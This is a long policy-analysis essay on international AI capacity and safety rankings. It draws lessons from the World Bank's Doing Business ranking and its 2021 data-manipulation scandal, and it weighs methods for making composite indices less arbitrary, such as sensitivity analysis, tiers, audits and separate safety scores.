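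Erkkilä found that the new AI indices closely resembled the old ones. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Oxford Insights edition he studied were specific to AI: whether a country had a national strategy, the number of AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars, and the number of AI research papers. The city ranking had no AI-specific indicators. Tortoise's index was the exception, taking 72 per cent of its data from companies such as LinkedIn and GitHub, but it was organised around much the same ideas. He concludes that the rankings present AI policy as a race for talent and data and leave little room for ethics or regulation.

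One episode supports his concern. In 2020 Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use on 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom, both among the leaders of the main ranking, did poorly on it. Oxford Insights left the results out of the main ranking, and Erkkilä notes that including them could have changed the order significantly. Oxford Insights' 2021 report said the index would return as a separate project.

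His study examines what the indices contain and recommend. It shows which way the rankings might push policy, but it does not track whether any government followed the recommendations.

Sioumalas-Christodoulou and Tympas (2025), in *AI metrics and policymaking*, compared global AI indices with national AI strategies, using close reading and topic modelling, a statistical method for finding recurring themes in text. They found that the strategies emphasise broad social and ethical priorities, while the indices concentrate on technology and economics. If governments had written their strategies mainly to score well, the two should match better. This is some evidence that rankings don't strongly influence policy, but it covers only the text of strategies, and a government that writes about ethics may still spend its money on supercomputers.

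### Where points are cheap

A government that wanted to climb would look for indicators it controls that cost little to improve. Stanford's 2024 edition had several. The figures below follow from the pillar and indicator weights that Fattorini and colleagues publish.

| Indicator | Most points it can add, out of 100 | What earns the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 4.4 | Having one |
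| AI laws passed | 4.4 | Passing the most that year |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings | 2.6 | Having the most |
| Supercomputers | 4.2 | Having the most |
| Notable machine learning models | 3.7 | Producing the most |
| Private AI investment | 3.6 | Attracting the most |
| Responsible AI papers, all six counts | 5.7 | Submitting the most to every conference |

A country earns more points for publishing a strategy than for leading the world in private AI investment, which the United States did in 2023 with $67 billion. To earn as many points from responsible AI as from publishing a strategy, a country would need to average 77 out of 100 across the six conferences. The strategy indicator is a yes or no, so a short document with no budget scores the same as a detailed plan with funding.

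The ranking counts AI laws regardless of their content, so a government could get credit for two laws by splitting one bill into two. If the leading country passes five AI laws in a year and the lowest passes none, each law is worth 0.88 points. A country would need about $16 billion more private investment to gain as much, twice what China attracted in 2023. In that year's ranking, 0.88 points would have lifted Singapore from tenth place past Japan, or France from sixth past the United Arab Emirates.

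Other indices have had similar weak points. Chatham House (2023) observes that a tally of AI projects may count a city council running software with a decades-old algorithm the same as a large search service built on the latest language technology. In the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index, a national strategy counted for 8.3 per cent of the total score. Erkkilä found three AI-specific indicators in an earlier edition, and the strategy is the only one that a ministry could produce on its own within a year.

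This criticism is weaker if almost every country already has an AI strategy, because the indicator then does little to separate them. More than 30 countries and regions had AI strategies by 2021, so most of Stanford's 36 countries probably had one by 2023. If 33 of them did, the indicator would put the other three 4.4 points behind without changing the order of the 33. Once every country had one, the highest and lowest values would be the same, and Stanford's scaling formula would fail because it would divide by zero.

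The reply is right about the top of the table, but the incentives act on countries that do not yet have the points. In an index of 195 governments, many are poor states without a strategy, and their scores are often close. In the 2025 Oxford Insights ranking, only 1.4 points separate the Philippines in 43rd place from Egypt in 52nd. The reply also does not apply to laws, because their number has no upper limit and the count appears to restart each year.

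None of this shows that any government published a strategy or passed a law to gain ranking points. Governments have other reasons to do both, and Stanford's team presents its tool partly as a guide for policymakers. Fattorini and colleagues write that countries in the crowded middle of the ranking can improve their standing through policies that directly strengthen their AI ecosystem. Policies that only add to a count used in the ranking would also improve a country's standing.

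### How states responded to Doing Business

The World Bank published Doing Business data from 2002 and a ranking of all countries from 2006. It used the ranking to encourage reform. A 2005 staff report compared it to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested whether the ranking encouraged reform, using press reports, data on reforms, an experiment with investors and a case study of India.

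Their press evidence is similar to the evidence available for AI. They collected 51 English-language stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. More than 60 per cent of the stories quoted a head of state, a minister or a deputy minister, and officials from half of the countries committed to a target. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Kazakhstan's wanted his to reach the top 30. Russia had set its targets by presidential decree in 2012, planning to rise from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018.

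Doshi and colleagues also found that by 2015 more than 50 states had government committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Countries with committees also gained about one place per reform, compared with about half a place for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms that would raise their rank.

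Governments that already wanted to reform were more likely to set up a committee, which weakens the comparison. Countries with and without committees were similar in income, growth, World Bank loans, type of government and initial rank, but those measures do not capture political will. The researchers also had no dates for the committees, so some may have started after the reforms credited to them. The gain per reform is more persuasive, since general enthusiasm for reform would explain why a country made more changes but not why each change brought a larger gain.

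To test whether publishing the ranking made a difference, the researchers also checked whether four measures of how hard it is to start a business (days, cost, number of procedures and minimum capital) improved faster in 134 countries from 2006 onwards. All four did when the analysis controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, economic conditions and previous figures. When it also allowed for a steady worldwide trend, only two effects remained, and neither was statistically strong. Costs were about 5 per cent lower and procedures about 2 per cent fewer than otherwise expected.

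Doshi and colleagues call these effects modest and point out that the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes any change in 2006 harder to detect. A more basic problem is that the analysis treats every country as ranked from the same year, so it has no unranked countries for comparison. Other worldwide changes around 2006 could have contributed to the effects.

The experiment gives cleaner evidence about why governments might care about rankings. The researchers asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. All received the same four economic figures, taken from India. One group was also told that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third was given no rank.

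Investors who saw an imaginary country ranked 30 scored it 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw it ranked 130. Those who saw no rank scored it almost as high as those who saw 30, so most of the gap came from the bad rank lowering scores. The paper's text reports the difference between no rank and a rank of 130 as highly significant in all four statistical tests, but its table of results shows that the difference was only marginally significant in the test that controlled for the investors' backgrounds. The experiment measured stated opinions, and Doshi and colleagues stress that it does not prove that a high rank brings investment.

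India is an example of how far a government may go to climb a ranking. Narendra Modi campaigned on the country's poor rank before he became prime minister in 2014, and later promised to take India from 130th to 50th, and then to 30th. His industry department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The central government agreed a 98-point plan with the states and ranked them on how well they implemented it. It also lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. India eventually rose 30 places in a single year, and Modi gave a speech to celebrate.

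The ranking seems to have influenced which reforms Modi chose, though Doshi and colleagues accept that he would have been a reformer without it. A list of proposals that matches an index's sub-indicators is much better evidence of such influence than a speech about a rank, and it is the kind of document to look for in AI policy.

### Reforms on paper

Doing Business mostly recorded formal rules, so a government could improve its score by changing the rules without changing what happened to firms. Doshi and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, who found that the ranking's figures differed greatly from the World Bank's own surveys of companies. In some countries that ranked low for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than firms in countries that ranked higher, and the same was true of many other categories.

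Some governments openly aimed reforms at the index. An Indonesian minister said in 2016 that his ministry had issued a regulation in response to the Bank's survey. In February 2008 Albania asked the Bank's reform unit to review a draft law on protecting investors, and its parliament passed the law unanimously a month later. Georgia set out to rise from 100th place to the top 20 in two years, and critics accused it of gaming the system.

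These reforms may still have had real benefits. A regulation written for a survey can save a company time, and Albania's investors may have gained from the new law. Doshi and colleagues compare the problem to schools that teach to the test, but leave open whether reforms made for the ranking were better or worse than others. Their results show that governments responded to the score, and the company surveys give reason to doubt that the score always reflected the conditions companies faced.

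### How the data were altered

The ranking ended because the Bank's own staff had altered its figures. In June 2020, employees reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the Bank paused the next report. In December, the World Bank (2020) announced corrections and the findings of an internal audit. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how the changes were made.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the changes raised China seven places to 78th. At the time, the World Bank was in sensitive negotiations over a capital increase, and a senior director took a remark by its chief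 executive, Kristalina Georgieva, to mean that the Bank should avoid angering China.

AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) reports that investigators found the Bank's leaders had pressured staff to alter data, and that Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September 2021, saying that trust in its research was vital.

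In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer writes that events justified his earlier worry about how easily country rankings could be manipulated. He had been responsible for the 2017 edition but had no part in the later changes. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, had also criticised the Bank for repeatedly changing its methods after seeing the data. The changes in method had lowered Chile's rank under President Michelle Bachelet, though the critics allowed that perhaps nobody had targeted her deliberately.

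The altered editions came after most of the evidence in Doshi and colleagues' study. Their data on reforms end in 2014, so the scandal does not undermine those results. But it shows that both governments and publishers can come to treat a rank as worth bargaining over.

### What carries over to AI

Doing Business measured days, fees and procedures, which a ministry could change by decree, but governments have less control over most of what counts in the AI capacity rankings. Most of the weight there is on papers, patents, private investment and computing power, which respond slowly to policy and depend on many people outside government. If governments chase points, they will probably use strategies, laws, task forces and announcements, which are quick to produce. A rise in patents would therefore be weak evidence of ranking pressure, and a new strategy timed to an index's deadline for evidence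 would be stronger.

AI rankings probably put less pressure on governments than Doing Business did, because none of them dominates the field and a government that does badly in one can usually point to another that places it higher. Between 2010 and 2017, Doing Business had more mentions in online media than seven rival indices combined, so a government that did badly in it could not easily point to another ranking that readers knew as well.

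Doing Business also had the World Bank's backing. Broome, Homolar and Kranke argue in *Bad science* that international organisations gain indirect power from benchmarks because people accept their expertise as legitimate. The Bank lent money, sent teams to advise on reforms, and answered over 160 queries from governments in one year. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the Doing Business indicators to decide which countries to fund. Among the publishers of the main AI capacity rankings, only the IMF lends to governments.

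National rivalry may instead make AI rankings more powerful. In a separate experiment by Doshi and colleagues, Indian citizens who learned that China had a high Doing Business rank considered India's own rank more important. Rivalry between countries is far more prominent in AI than it was in business registration.

The conditions that led to the altered data also exist in AI rankings. The Bank had something to gain from a country it was ranking. Oxford Insights sells advice to governments and invites them to send evidence for its index, and Chinese state bodies fund several of the rankings that include China. Inviting evidence is a sensible way to fix mistakes, but it also lets governments lobby, as India did at the Bank. Manipulated figures can also spread, because indices use one another's data. Erkkilä found that the Oliver Wyman Forum's city ranking for AI readiness used Doing Business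 data.

Evidence that AI rankings cause governments to change policy is missing. Governments around the world have been writing AI policy since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so comparing policies before and after a ranking appeared would mostly capture that general trend. A better study would compare governments that a ranking affected with similar ones that it did not.

Researchers could use changes to the rankings to test whether governments respond to them. Tortoise expanded from 62 countries in 2023 to 83 in 2024 and 93 in 2025, so newly ranked countries could be compared with similar ones still outside the index. This would avoid the main weakness of the Doing Business analysis, which treated all countries as becoming ranked at the same time. Oxford Insights has also redesigned its index. If governments change policy to gain points, those that watch the index closely should now do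 more in the areas it added, such as AI adoption in public services. The January 2026 correction could also help, since it changed countries' ranks for reasons unrelated to their policies.

Any such study would need dated records of what governments did. The OECD's policy observatory catalogues national strategies and policies, which would be a good start. Nobody has repeated the investor experiment with AI rankings, so the belief that a good AI rank attracts investment is untested.

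### Could a ranking push governments towards safety?

Pressure from rankings can push governments toward changes other than deregulation. When the World Bank included data on women's legal rights in the Doing Business ranking, Saudi Arabia and similar countries fell. Governments that want to climb will work on whatever the publisher counts. The publisher can also remove a subject, as the Bank did with its labour indicators after trade unions and the International Labour Organization criticised them for neglecting workers.

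Doing Business is usually cited as a ranking that weakened protections. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) claims that the ranking started a race to the bottom in which governments dismantled labour, social and environmental safeguards. The institute had campaigned for years to end the report, and its claim goes further than the evidence from Doshi and colleagues, who did not measure what reforms did to safeguards. But the ranking did give governments an incentive to weaken them, because it rewarded almost any rule change that cut the time or cost of doing business, whatever purpose the rule served.

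AI capacity rankings do not have quite the same fault, because most of them leave safety out, so a government loses no points directly by requiring tests of powerful models. The greater danger is that governments give safety less attention than the subjects the rankings score, or avoid a rule because it might discourage investment.

A ranking of safety capacity might do more to change what it measures than rankings of AI capacity do. Governments are largely responsible for testing bodies, legal powers and incident reporting, so a minister who wanted a better rank could do something about it within a few years. The minister could also seek a better rank without improving safety, for example by opening an institute with no staff. Existing safety rankings have given credit on weak evidence, as with Argentina's cybercrime unit, and those that subtract points for recorded incidents give governments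 a reason not to look for incidents.

To put pressure on governments, a ranking also needs readers whose reactions matter to them. Governments cared about Doing Business partly because they thought investors read it, but it is unclear who would punish a country for a poor safety rank. Voters might, especially after an accident, but investors might prefer the country with fewer rules. If a safety rank worked as the Doing Business rank did in the investor experiment, a bad rank would hurt a country more than a good one would help it, so the ranking would influence low-ranked governments more than high-ranked ones.

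The governments that matter most for AI risk, those whose companies build the most advanced models, already do well in several of these rankings. The United States comes first in both the *Global Index for AI Safety* and Fudan's index, so neither gives its government much reason to do more.

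## How could a ranking be made less dependent on arbitrary choices?

Every composite index requires someone to choose its indicators, scales and weights, so no method can remove judgement from a ranking. Publishers can still justify their choices, test how much the results depend on them, or leave out the steps that are hardest to defend. According to Campello and colleagues, the European Commission advises index builders to justify weights with strong ethical, scientific or legal arguments and to run sensitivity analyses. The OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, is an example of what careful design can achieve.

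### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD's Recommendation on AI contains ten principles. Five describe qualities that AI should have, such as transparency, safety and respect for human rights, and five are recommendations to governments. The index has one component for each of the OECD's recommendations to governments:

- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
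- shaping the governance and policy environment
- building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation for trustworthy AI

This structure removes one arbitrary choice, which is what to include. Stanford's team chose the pillars of AI vibrancy itself, whereas governments had negotiated the OECD's list before the index existed. But the Recommendation does not state how much research should count relative to, say, retraining workers, so the OECD still had to choose weights.

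The foreword to the OECD's technical paper (2026) lists the usual steps of harmonising the data, filling gaps, normalising, weighting and aggregating. The paper gives results for 2023 and 2024 and checks their robustness and sensitivity, according to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. The results differ widely between countries and between components. Weights matter most when countries do well on some components and badly on others, so these checks are particularly important here.

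Publishing two years of results together gives readers a starting point for comparison, which Oxford Insights did not provide when it redesigned its index. The OECD can also add new indicators as it develops them, which keeps the index up to date but makes results harder to compare over time, and the OECD warns readers to interpret year-to-year changes with care.

The OECD says the index is not meant as a country ranking, an absolute measure of how far a country has carried out the Recommendation, or a measure of overall AI readiness. Its website has country profiles and a separate page for the components. But anyone can sort comparable scores into a ranking, and journalists usually do. Four days after the index was published, a news site covered a different OECD index, on digital government, under the headline *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026).

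Wide consultation made the index less dependent on one team's preferences. The expert group met eight times over two years and included people from Stanford, several OECD directorates and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). OECD staff also presented the work five times to the working party through which governments oversee AI policy.

Consultation can delay an index and create conflicts of interest. The OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier plan, said the index would inform a 2024 review of how countries had carried out the Recommendation, but the index appeared two years later. Under the plan, governments would also endorse the method. Their endorsement makes it harder for a minister to dismiss a bad result, but governments have an interest in approving a method that does not embarrass them.

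The treatment of safety also changed. The earlier plan was to use all ten principles and assess how trustworthy and innovative AI policies and practices are. The published index has components only for the five recommendations to governments. Safety belongs to the other five principles, so it has no component of its own. Trustworthiness is assessed mainly through the components on governance and international co-operation, which cover what governments do about AI, not whether the systems in use are safe.

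The index covers only OECD members, so it leaves out China and India. The OECD plans to add other countries that have endorsed the Recommendation once it has comparable data.

### Testing all the choices at once

Most published sensitivity analyses change one choice at a time. InCiSE's *Sensitivity analysis*, for an index that compares national civil services, is a careful example. One test removes the weights on individual statistics. Three others normalise the data before filling in missing values instead of afterwards, using ranks, min-max scaling and z-scores respectively.

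Testing choices separately can miss the effect of changing two together. In the invented example from the opening section, country A scores 90 for capacity and 30 for safety, while country C scores 70 for capacity and 55 for safety.

| Method | A | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, safety at 20% | 78.0 | 67.0 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, safety at 35% | 69.0 | 64.8 | A |
| Geometric mean, safety at 20% | 72.2 | 66.7 | A |
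| Geometric mean, safety at 35% | 61.3 | 64.3 | C |

Someone who tested the weight and the type of mean separately would conclude that A's lead was secure, but changing both puts C ahead.

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed a solution in a 2005 article, *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, which they tried out on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. Their approach, a Monte Carlo analysis, treats every disputed choice as uncertain:

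1. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, such as four ways of scaling, two kinds of mean and three ways of filling gaps. These alone make 24 combinations.
2. A computer picks one option for each choice at random, draws a set of weights and calculates the ranking.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and records every country's place in every run.
4. The analyst calculates how much of the variation in a country's place comes from each choice, alone and in combination with the others.

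The random-weight tests of Tortoise's index did this only for the weights. The fourth step is the most useful addition because a publisher can use it to decide where to focus its effort. If most of Russia's change in rank in Stanford's ranking came from the treatment of missing data, better data would help more than further debate about weights.

The analyst still decides which options are reasonable. Including bad methods makes the results vary so widely that they mean little, while testing only a few options can make a fragile ranking look stable. A publisher with a stake in the result could be tempted to test only a few. The method also works only with the indicators the analyst has. Thousands of runs on Stanford's 42 indicators would not reveal that the index has no measure of business use.

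### Ranges and tiers

A publisher that runs such tests can give each country a range of ranks instead of a single rank. For example, across the three resilience weights in the Oxford Insights recalculation, China ranks seventh or eighth, and the United Arab Emirates ranges from 19th to 47th. These ranges show how much each country's rank depends on the resilience weight, which the published ranks of eighth and 19th do not.

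A range of ranks reflects only the choices that the builder varied. The Philippines ranks 42nd or 43rd under the same three weights, but it ranked 49th before Oxford Insights corrected its data. A realistic range would also have to allow for errors in the data, and few publishers know how large those errors are.

A simpler method is to group countries with similar scores into tiers and leave them unordered within each tier. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece, treats France (88.8 points), the United States (88.7) and Norway (88.5) as one cluster because the gaps between them are too small to matter. In Stanford's 2025 ranking, the top three countries would each have their own tier, and the countries ranked fourth to tenth, whose scores are close, would share one.

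Tiers work best when there are natural gaps between scores. If the scores are evenly spread, a tier boundary will separate two nearly identical countries, and where to put that boundary becomes the arbitrary choice. A country just below it may also move up a whole tier by signing one more declaration. Tiered rankings also get less attention because ties make poor headlines.

### Outside audits

The JRC audits composite indices for their publishers, as it did for the 2012 edition of the Global Innovation Index. The auditors check whether the indicators in each pillar belong together statistically and whether each pillar affects the index about as much as its builders intended. They also rerun the index with other weights, means and treatments of missing data, so readers get a range for each country from someone other than the publisher. An early version of the Stanford team's paper, *Global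 AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), mentions the JRC's free COIN Tool, which builders can use to do some of these checks themselves.

If auditors recalculated scores from the raw data before publication, they might catch errors like the one in Oxford Insights' December 2025 edition. They would also notice implausible estimates, such as North Korea's score for the development and diffusion of AI.

An audit mainly tests whether an index is consistent, so a measure of e-commerce readiness could pass every statistical test even if its publisher called it AI readiness. Auditors can also lose their independence. JRC experts sat in the OECD.AI Index's expert group, which probably improved the index, but they would be less independent auditors of it than outsiders. The JRC also has its own AI index, the AI Watch Index, which is one of the nine that Puerta Pereira compares.

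### Letting users or countries choose the weights

Stanford's sliders let readers choose the weights. Someone who thinks infrastructure matters twice as much as research can see the resulting ranking in seconds. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions, has offered a similar choice since 2011. Sliders are a good way to learn how sensitive a ranking is to its weights, but they don't produce a shared result to discuss, so newspapers and ministries quote the default. An official can also move the sliders until their country looks good and quote that version. The publisher could reduce this problem by collecting users' weights and showing how often each country came first under them.

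The "benefit of the doubt" method goes further and gives each country the weights that suit it best. It comes from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations. For a country c with pillar scores s, the method searches for the weights w that maximise this ratio:

score = 100 × (c's total with weights w) ÷ (highest total that any country gets with weights w)

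A country that still scores badly cannot blame the publisher's choice of weights, because no other weights would have helped it more. The table shows new calculations from the Oxford Insights data that apply this method to the capacity and resilience scores of the eight governments compared earlier.

| Government | Best possible score | Weight on resilience that gives this score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | Up to 48% |
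| France | 100 | 48% to 83% |
| Denmark | 100 | 83% or more |
| China | 91.2 | 48% |
| Netherlands | 87.6 | 0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 81.3 | 0% |
| Egypt | 71.3 | 48% |
| Philippines | 70.8 | 48% |

Three governments tie for first place, and ties become more common with more pillars because each one gives countries another way to be the best at something. The totals also use different weights, so China's 91.2 and the Netherlands' 87.6 aren't on the same scale in the usual sense.

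The method is particularly unsuitable for safety. The Emirates' score gives no weight to resilience, the country's weakest result. A ranking's builder can prevent this by setting a minimum weight, but that means choosing weights again. If resilience had to carry at least a third of the weight, the Emirates' score would fall to 73.3.

The right-hand column may be more useful than the scores. Denmark comes first only if resilience carries at least 83 per cent of the total weight, which few people would accept. Campello and colleagues describe a related measure, the central weight vector, which shows what weights would typically put a given country first, so that readers can judge those weights for themselves.

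### Should anyone compute a total?

All these remedies keep the total score and try to make it more reliable, but some researchers think nobody should compute one. Saltelli's 2007 article *Composite indicators between analysis and advocacy* describes the dispute using two camps identified by the Canadian economist Andrew Sharpe. The "aggregators" believe that a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts journalists and, through them, politicians. The "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider any weights arbitrary.

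Saltelli himself accepts that composite indices can be useful in public debate if their builders test them and open them to challenge. *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices* (Greco, Ishizaka, Tasiou and Torrisi, 2019) reviews the methods for building these indices and finds that no weighting scheme is above criticism. Non-aggregators can take this as proof of their case, but aggregators can reply that most statistics are also open to criticism, and that the answer is to test the index and publish the results.

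People who oppose combining indicators into one score can use a dashboard instead, which presents the indicators side by side without a total. Stanford publishes one as well as its ranking. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters, on subjects from research to public opinion, and warns that the data "does not point in a single direction". Dashboards avoid weights, but someone still chooses which indicators to include and which to put first. They also take more work to read. The 2026 report runs to 423 pages, according to Fudan University, and a government can pick the one chart on which it does well.

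The history of Doing Business supports the aggregators' claim that an overall rank attracts attention, since Modi and other leaders set targets for theirs. But that attention also made the rank worth manipulating. The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, first published in 2024, which scores three pillars and ten topics but gives no overall ranking. Comparing how strongly governments respond to the two reports would be a good test of how much an overall rank matters.

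Whether to combine AI scores into a single total can reasonably depend on what they measure. In Tortoise's index, research, development and commercial ventures are so closely correlated that their weights matter little, and combining them loses little information. The objection to combining scores is much stronger when a total includes both capacity and safety, because the two can differ widely and there is no accepted way to decide how many research papers make up for the lack of a regulator.

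### Separate scores for capacity and safety

A publisher could therefore report separate scores for capacity and safety without adding them into a total. Readers need both scores to check whether governance keeps pace with AI development, which is the principle behind the AGILE Index from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (2024). That index nevertheless adds the two into a single total.

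Reporting capacity and resilience as separate scores shows which pairs of governments can be ranked without choosing weights. The eight governments in the table above form 28 pairs, and in 19 of them one government leads on both scores. The order of the other nine, including the United States and France, the Netherlands and Denmark, and the Emirates and Egypt, depends on how much each score counts.

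They also make it easier to hold some countries to a higher safety standard than others. Instead of the single minimum safety score discussed earlier, a publisher could set a standard that rises with capacity, so that a country whose companies build the most advanced models would need stronger safeguards than one that only uses them. Setting that standard would take judgement, and the available safety scores differ too much to support a precise one.

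The main drawback of a separate safety score is that it may get less attention. Newspapers that report India's third place for vibrancy may not mention a second table where it does worse. A separate score is also easier for a publisher to drop when money is short. Printing both scores in the same row of one table, with the rows in alphabetical order, would make it harder to quote one without the other.

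### Measuring whether safety institutions work

Better safety statistics would help more than any of these calculations, because existing indices mostly count documents and institutions. Fudan University points out in a commentary on Stanford's 2026 report that more regulation has not meant effective risk governance. An index could instead measure what a country's institutions can do.

| What indices usually count | What they could measure | Possible evidence | Problem |
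|---|---|---|---|
| A safety institute exists | Technical staff, budget, and access to models before release | Budget documents, agreements with developers, published tests | Some agreements and test results are secret |
| Number of AI laws | Whether a regulator can demand information or stop a product, and whether it has done so | Legal texts and enforcement records | An unused power may deter companies or may be neglected |
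| Incidents in the news | Whether companies must report serious incidents, and how often reports lead to an investigation | Reporting rules and regulators' annual reports | Few countries have such rules |
| Safety papers | Whether developers use the findings | Developers' safety documentation | Influence is hard to trace |

A ranking's builder could arrange such measures as steps. A country would reach the first step when it has a testing body, the second when that body has qualified staff and a budget, the third when the body tests advanced models before release, and the fourth when a regulator can act on the results. A country could not skip a step, so signing a declaration or publishing many papers would not make up for a testing body without staff. Argentina's cybercrime unit would not put the country on the first step unless the unit tested AI systems.

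Evidence of this kind is expensive because someone has to read budgets and laws in dozens of languages and judge what they show. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses one expert per country. If an index had two people score each country separately and published how often they disagreed, readers could see how reliable the judgements are, at roughly twice the cost. An index that covers 40 countries could afford this more easily than one that covers 195.

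The steps also need a rule for countries that share institutions. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for all member states, so a member such as Denmark may not need its own testing body. Giving every member full credit would ignore whether its own authorities can act on what the Commission finds, and giving none would leave out the Act, as the *Global Index for AI Safety* does. Partial credit is probably fairest, but whoever builds the ranking would have to choose the fraction.
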